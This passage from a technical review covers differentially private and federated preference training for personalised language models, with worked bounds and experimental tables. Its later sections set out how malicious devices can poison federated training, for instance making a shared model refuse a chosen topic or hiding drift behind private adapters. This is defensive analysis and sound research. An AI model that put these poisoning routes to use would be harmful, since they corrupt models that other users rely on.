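A second test, on opinion questions from many countries, covers more useful values of ε. Qi and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers matched the distribution of human answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The untrained model scored 0.686, and training without privacy raised this to 0.843. Randomised response reached 0.836 at ε = 5 but only 0.748 at ε = 1, which is about 40% of the improvement achieved without privacy.

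The table gives each method's result next to that of its closest non-private equivalent. The measures differ between rows, so the two right-hand columns can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Protected unit | ε | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO, 3B Qwen | One label | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Randomised response, opinion questions | One label | 1 | 0.748 | 0.843 |
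| Ranked lists, 7B Mistral | One response's place in one list | 1 | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| DPPrefSyn | One whole pair | 2 | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| Decoupled reward model | One whole pair | 1 | 59.4% | Not reported |
| DP-SGD, 3B Qwen | One whole pair | 16 | 55% | 64% |

### Protecting everything a user contributed

None of the methods in the table protects a whole user. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do this for labels, in an ordinary reward model that all users share. They first show why randomised response is a poor way to do it. If each user gives m labels, each label gets only ε/m. With n users, d parameters and a large m, the bound on the reward model's error is proportional to

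(d / ε) × √(m / n)

If users supply four times as many choices, the bound doubles, so extra data makes things worse.

Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, averages the parameter changes computed from all of one user's pairs. The more pairs each user supplies, the less these averages vary by chance and the closer they are to one another. The method removes outliers, then adds just enough noise to hide any one user's small remaining influence. Its error bound is proportional to d√d / (√m × n × ε), so quadrupling the number of pairs per user halves it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no user-level method can achieve a worst-case error below about d / √(nm) + √d / (√m × n × ε). The gap between the two bounds grows with the number of parameters. In their experiments on sentiment and summarisation, AUP-RLHF outperformed other user-level methods.

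Users' averages converge only if everyone has the same underlying reward, as the theory assumes. In a personalised model, the averages also differ because users' tastes do, and collecting more choices from each user will not remove that difference. Outlier removal would then tend to exclude people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

### The limit on personalisation

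The guarantees so far apply to the shared training pool. A provider might also want to protect the user record in the same way, so that nobody who reads a personalised answer can learn much about the record behind it. This conflicts directly with personalisation, which is meant to make the answer depend on the record.

Suppose that the answer a user receives must be differentially private with respect to that user's whole record, at ε = 1 and δ = 0. Suppose also that users who want concise answers get them 90% of the time, and so get a detailed answer 10% of the time. A user who wants detail has a different record, but the definition must hold for any two records. Taking O to be the set of detailed answers,

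P(detailed, for a user who wants detail) ≤ e × P(detailed, for a user who wants concise answers) = 2.718 × 0.1 ≈ 0.27

Users who want detail therefore get it at most 27% of the time. The proof involves only records and answers, so it applies to an encoder, a set of weights or a text profile.

A system that treats both types equally can serve the second type better by serving the first worse. If each type gets its preferred style with probability p, the same inequality gives p ≤ e(1 − p), so p is at most e / (1 + e), or 73%. A system that already knows a user's type can reach this limit by applying randomised response to the type. It must do this once and keep the result, because randomising again for every answer would add to ε, so 27% of users get the wrong style permanently.

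The limit is stricter when there are more styles to choose from. With K styles and users who each want a different one, users get the style they want at an average rate of at most e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1), which is 23% for ten styles at ε = 1. In the two-style example, giving both types of user what they want 90% of the time requires ε of at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and 99% requires about 4.6. These values apply to a single answer, or to any number of answers based on one stored result.

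### Joint differential privacy

The same obstacle arises in game theory. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, studied a system that collects many people's preferences and privately recommends an action to each person. For example, people may be choosing between the beach and the mountains, and their enjoyment of either depends on how many others go. The best recommendation for a person depends heavily on what that person wants, so it can't be private with respect to their own preferences.

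Their solution, which they published in full in 2014, is joint differential privacy. It requires only that the outputs to everyone else be private with respect to one person's data:

P(M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Here D and D′ differ only in user i's data, and M₋ᵢ is the list of outputs to all users except i. User i's own output may depend on that user's data without limit. Because the condition covers the whole list at once, it still holds if all the other users pool their outputs.

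This suits a personalised language model well. The developer trains the shared parts, such as an encoder or a table of base rewards, with user-level differential privacy. The system then computes each person's user latent from their own record and uses it only in their answers. User i's data affects other people's answers only through the shared parts, which are already private, so the whole system satisfies the joint definition. The 27% limit no longer applies, and a user with a long record can get their preferred style almost every time.

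The provider still holds the record in readable form, so a breach, a court order or a bankruptcy sale can expose it. Anyone who sees the user's output, including a thief with access to the account, may learn about the user from it. The definition also assumes that only the user receives that output. When an assistant writes to a hotel or a landlord on the user's behalf, the recipient sees text that can depend on the record without limit. A request for a refrigerator for medical supplies reveals as much as it would without the privacy guarantee.

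### User-level guarantees for personalised models

No published method appears to combine a personalised reward model for language models with a tested user-level privacy guarantee. AUP-RLHF provides such a guarantee but learns a single reward model for all users. Jiang et al. and Chen et al. both leave user-level protection to future work, and the decoupled method does not address users with different preferences.

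A rough calculation suggests that a research data set the size of PRISM, with 1,500 people, is far too small to apply such a method directly, but that a large provider probably has enough users. LoRe's table of eight base rewards, built on embeddings of 4,096 numbers, has 32,768 entries. Suppose that in one training step each user proposes a change to the table of length at most C, and the provider averages the proposals and adds Gaussian noise for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With 1,000 users, the noise would be about 1.8C long, while the average can be at most C long. With a million users, the noise would shrink to about 0.002C. Training takes many steps that share the same ε, so it would need more users than this single step does.

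First compressing the embeddings to 20 numbers per response, as in DPPrefSyn, would shrink the table to 160 entries and reduce the noise for 1,000 users to about 0.12C per step. The compression would also have to be private at the user level, and it might discard less common differences in taste because it keeps the directions in which the pool varies most.

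## Learning on users' own devices, and the effect on poisoning defences

In most of the private training methods described so far, the provider still collects everyone's choices. Federated learning leaves the raw data on the devices that recorded it, which can include a hospital's or law firm's own server, and trains the shared model there. The devices send back changes to the model instead of data, and the provider's server averages the changes.

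### One round of training

Suppose a reward depends only on brevity. The server holds a shared weight of 0.80, and each device holds a private deviation that starts at zero. One user's true weight is 1.04 and another's is 0.56. A round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the shared weight to both devices.
2. Each device trains on its own user's choices, adjusting the private deviation and its copy of the shared weight together. The reward depends only on their sum, so every training step moves both by the same amount. The first user's device has to add 0.24 in total, so it raises each by 0.12. The other device lowers each by 0.12.
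3. Each device returns the change in its copy of the shared weight, +0.12 or −0.12, and keeps the deviation.
4. The server averages the two changes. They cancel out, so the shared weight stays at 0.80.

In the next round, the first device starts from 0.80 + 0.12, which is 0.12 too low, so it returns +0.06. The returned changes keep halving, and the deviations approach 0.24 and −0.24, the values that give both users the right reward.

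Real systems have far more parameters, and often only some devices take part in each round. The private part may be a small adapter or a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. It could also be the user latent, although the best-known attempt to federate VPL does not keep that private.

### FedVPA-GP

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* introduced FedVPA-GP in May 2026. The method trains a VPL-style encoder across devices, where posterior collapse, in which z stops carrying information about the user, is more likely than when the data is pooled centrally.

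The main reason is the penalty for moving z away from the prior. In the two-type example, z had to help predict at least four choices to justify the full penalty, and a device with three preference pairs has too few. With so few pairs, the estimate of z is also noisy. Because all the pairs on a device come from one user, the device can fit that user by changing its copy of the shared weights, without using z. Averaging then cancels those changes against other users' changes.

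FedVPA-GP makes the penalty smaller by replacing the standard bell curve with a mixture of other users' curves:

p(z) = w₁ × N(z; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂ × N(z; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each N is the bell curve that another device inferred for its user in the previous round, and the weights w add up to one. Suppose z is a single number and a user's curve is centred on 2 with a variance of 1. The penalty against a standard bell curve is 2. It falls to about 0.64 if half the mixture lies around 2 and half around −2, and to zero if the device puts all the weight on the similar users. Each device learns its own weights and keeps them. The "Gumbel-Softmax" in the name refers to random noise that the device adds while learning the weights so that it tries out different users.

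A mixture of collapsed curves is itself collapsed, so FedVPA-GP also pushes users' latents apart. The server groups users' average latents into equal-sized clusters and assigns each cluster a target at right angles to the others. Training then pulls each user's z towards their cluster's target. Once the encoder and reward model are ready, the provider trains a single language model centrally, with z as an extra input.

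The team tested this on HH-RLHF by giving half the devices only pairs about helpfulness and the other half only pairs about harmlessness. These are the rates at which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma:

| Method | Helpfulness, 10 devices | Harmlessness, 10 devices | Helpfulness, 100 devices | Harmlessness, 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
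| Federated DPO, one model for all | 52% | 83% | 41% | 75% |
| Federated VPL, standard prior | 67% | 89% | 53% | 80% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73% | 96% | 60% | 92% |

FedVPA-GP also did well on new users, whose latents it inferred without further training. Its helpfulness score was 65% for users it had trained on and 63% for new ones, whereas federated VPL's dropped from 56% to 49%. Each evaluation used at most 30 answers, so a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. Still, FedVPA-GP came first in all 12 main comparisons, which included a smaller model and an intermediate number of devices.

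It is less clear that the user latent, z, explains the gains. The paper describes federated VPL as collapsed, yet with ten devices it beats federated DPO on helpfulness by about 14 points, compared with 21 for FedVPA-GP. A model that ignored z should not have had this advantage. The published formula is also puzzling. The reward model chooses between options "A" and "B", and z adds an amount to each option's score that doesn't depend on the responses. For a fixed z, this can favour whichever response comes first, but it cannot favour harmless responses over helpful ones. In training, the encoder computes z from the chosen and rejected responses of the same pair whose label the model then predicts, so z may carry information about that label instead of a lasting preference.

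The clusters raise a similar doubt. Two clusters of equal size suit the team's original population, which was split evenly between two kinds of user. When the team changed the split to 80/20, equal clusters had to mix the two kinds, but the scores changed by only about two points.

### pFedDPO

Jiang and Sarkar (2026) present pFedDPO, a method that closely matches the brevity example, in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*. The server sends a base language model to each device, which combines it with a private adapter and trains both with DPO. The device keeps the adapter and returns only the changes to the base model.

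Jiang and Sarkar prove a bound on how well the shared base trains. In ordinary federated DPO, the bound includes a term for how much the devices' training directions differ, and more rounds of training do not remove it. Private adapters can shrink this term by absorbing some of the differences, but they add an error that depends on how fully each adapter has trained. The reduction is not guaranteed when users' adapters change the model in unrelated ways.

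The experiments are too small to show a benefit to users. Five devices, each with 120 pairs, trained a model of 82 million parameters, and the team measured accuracy on the same pairs used for training. On Reddit comments, pFedDPO scored about 80% and ordinary federated DPO about 82%. On HH-RLHF, the figures were about 95% and 92%. The team describes the devices' data as differing in distribution in the main text, but states in the limitations section that it divided the pairs at random. If so, the devices had no systematic differences in taste for the adapters to learn. The Reddit labels also come from community votes, not from one person's choices.

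Returning changes to the whole base model also requires large uploads. For a model with 70 billion parameters at four bytes each, every device would have to upload 280 gigabytes per round. FedVPA-GP freezes the base model and sends only small added parts.

### One starting model or several

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (August 2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues found that one starting model can be enough for users who disagree, without training a separate one for each group. They simulated 40 users in four equal groups, who preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers and either humorous or serious ones. Each user then fine-tuned a starting model on their own choices.

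| Starting model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, federated | 50.40% | 93.45% |
| One model, trained on pooled data | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| One model per true group, trained on pooled data | 92.20% | 91.45% |

Both single models start out no better than guessing, but the pooled model's mistakes are larger. When it is wrong, it favours the wrong response by an average of about 16 units of reward, compared with 2.3 for the federated model. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging cancels users' opposing preferences but keeps the ability to tell an elementary answer from an advanced one, which all users need. A few local training steps are then enough for the model to learn which kind of answer a user prefers.

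The two-point lead over the group models is small, and those models also differ in using pooled data. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), a dissertation by the same lead researcher, provides a cleaner comparison. In that work, one federated model also beat several federated ones after fine-tuning, both on the simulated users and on 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries. But those annotators had supplied about 4,250 pairs each on average and the simulated users had about 1,200 each for training, whereas PRISM's participants had a median of 19.

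Grouping users may matter more when each user has little data. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, trained a starting model for each cluster of users and adapted it with 20 local examples. On two data sets with two language models, this scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a baseline using ordinary federated averaging. Their method also trains the starting models to adapt quickly, so the clustering may not account for all of the improvement.

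A single shared model is also harder to justify when groups differ in size. When Kim and colleagues made two groups three times as large as the others, the opposing preferences no longer cancelled out, and the shared model started too far from what the smaller groups wanted. To correct this, their method, FedGD, estimates the groups during training and samples devices equally from each.

### What the updates reveal

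None of these methods sends raw preference pairs to the provider, but other information leaves the device.

| Method | What the device returns | What stays on the device |
|---|---|---|
| FedVPA-GP | Changes to the added parts; mean and variance of z; number of pairs | Preference pairs; weights on other users |
| pFedDPO | Changes to the whole base model | Preference pairs; adapter |
| FedGD | Changes to the shared reward model | Preference pairs; fine-tuned personal model |

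FedVPA-GP gives the provider each user's inferred preferences, but not the choices behind them, although its abstract claims to separate users' preferences "without compromising privacy". Each device uploads a latent representing its user's preferences to the server, which sends it to other users' devices to build their mixtures.

Keeping the personal part on the device doesn't necessarily hide it either. In the brevity example, the first device returned +0.12, then +0.06, then +0.03. The running total of these updates equals the private deviation, because each training step changes the shared and private numbers equally. Over further rounds, the total approaches 0.24. An adapter has a more complicated relationship to the base model, so adding up the updates would not recover it, but the same choices shape both.

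An update can even reveal individual choices. Suppose the shared part is a linear reward with 4,096 weights, and a device takes one training step on 20 pairs. The update is then

η × (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₂₀d₂₀)

Here η is the step size, and each d is the difference between the embeddings of responses A and B. Each c is positive if the user chose A and negative if the user chose B. A provider that served those responses can compute every d. The 20 d vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, will almost always be linearly independent, so the provider can solve for every c and learn all 20 choices. Many training steps in a deep network make this much harder, but Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that attackers can reconstruct local data from updates. They add that pFedDPO's full-size updates may leak more than small ones.

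Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel in the total, so the server can compute the average without anyone reading an individual update. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) note in *Vision Paper* that developers have not yet built secure aggregation into preference training. The average can still reveal something about a user, especially when few devices take part.

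A formal privacy guarantee requires noise, and neither FedVPA-GP nor pFedDPO adds any. The noise must be large when each device has to hide its own update. In a small test by Jiang and colleagues, devices trained 4,096 parameters and added noise before sending anything. By their formula, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise vector is about 310 times as long as the largest update the method allows. Averaging over many devices reduces the noise, but a single noisy update is almost useless, even to a provider that wants to check it for poisoning.

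### Poisoning that the provider cannot inspect

The trimming defence for DPO calculates how much each label would matter if someone had flipped it, which requires the labelled texts. In federated learning the provider doesn't have those texts, and an attacker can also send an update that no real data would produce. *Vision Paper* argues that malicious devices "can influence only their local contribution", but the server averages that contribution into everyone's model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that malicious devices can make a shared model refuse to discuss a chosen topic, and that refusals generally increase with the number of malicious devices.

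If the provider can see individual updates, it can discard the unusual ones or replace the average with a median. Suppose nine devices return +0.1 for brevity and one returns −0.3. The median is +0.1, so the tenth device has no effect, whether its owner is an attacker or just likes detailed answers. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions, whose updates could look the same as those of an attacker spreading medical misinformation. They know of no method that can tell the two apart. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) also describes an attack that gets past many such filters by disguising its updates as ordinary ones.

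Correcting for unequal group sizes could make poisoning easier. If a server samples equally from a group of 15 devices and a group of five, each device in the smaller group takes part three times as often. An attacker whose accounts formed a small group of their own would gain influence in the same way.

Keeping part of the model private can also conceal an attack. Jiang and Sarkar warn that the server cannot inspect pFedDPO's adapters, which may hide the purpose of a malicious update. In the brevity example, honest users' private deviations can also hide the damage. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of the devices and returns +0.1 in every round, while each honest device trains until it fits its user. Without private deviations, the honest devices' updates counteract the attack, and the shared weight settles only about 0.011 too high. With private deviations, the honest devices correct most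 of the error privately, so their updates counteract the attack less. The shared weight then rises by about 0.005 per round with no limit, and is about 1 too high after 200 rounds. Existing users barely notice, since their own rewards are off by only 0.01, but a new user with no recorded choices gets the full error.

A penalty on large deviations would eventually stop this drift. The provider could also catch the attacker by tracking each device's changes over time, because only honest devices' changes shrink. Secure aggregation would prevent this tracking, since the provider would see only the total across devices.

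Jiang and colleagues suggest checking proposed preferences against known safe behaviour on a fixed set of prompts. A provider could run this check on the averaged model without seeing any user's update. It would catch changes that those prompts cover but could easily miss an attack on one rare subject.

### How differential privacy limits poisoning

Noise makes an individual attacker harder to spot, but it also limits what a few attackers can achieve. Suppose training is differentially private with δ = 0, and an attacker alters m records. Changing them one at a time multiplies the probability of any given result by at most e^ε at each step, so after m changes

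P(result with m altered records) ≤ e^(mε) × P(result with the true records)

Take ε = 0.1 and a harmful result that has a 1% chance with the true records.

| Altered records | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance of the harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.35% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 22,026 | No useful limit |

The bound passes 100% at 47 altered records, or at 139 if the harmful result began with a chance of one in a million. Neither number depends on the size of the pool, so the guarantee still holds for large pools, where Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO gives no protection. But 100 records are only 0.01% of a pool of a million, and an attacker could easily supply that many.

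Most private training uses Gaussian noise, which gives a guarantee with a positive δ. This adds δ × (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1) to the bound. With δ = 0.00001, the added term is only 0.00016 for ten records but more than 2 for 100. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound for 100 records guarantees nothing.

The strength of the guarantee against poisoning depends on whether privacy is defined per record or per user. With record-level privacy, m counts pairs, so one account that submits 100 false pairs is enough to make the guarantee too weak to be useful. With user-level privacy, m counts accounts, so ten false accounts count as ten however many pairs they submit. But user-level privacy requires a limit on the size of every account's update. If the server enforces the limit, it needs access to each update, and if the devices enforce it, an attacker's device can ignore it. Combining the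 guarantee with secure aggregation therefore requires devices to prove that they obeyed the limit without revealing their updates.

The bound applies equally to honest users, so ten people with an unusual taste can make any result of the shared training at most 2.7 times as likely. A personalised system can still serve them through the parts of the model that are private to each user, as long as the shared part can already represent their taste. If it can't, the noise that protects the model from ten attackers also makes their taste hard to learn.

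The FedVPA-GP and pFedDPO experiments include neither privacy noise nor malicious devices, so they don't show how these effects combine. Jiang and colleagues propose, but have not built, a benchmark that would divide preference data by language, subject or demographic group and make 10% of the devices malicious. It would report results for honest users only, including the worst-served one. To test the combination, it would also need to add privacy noise and count how many honest users with rare tastes each defence excludes.
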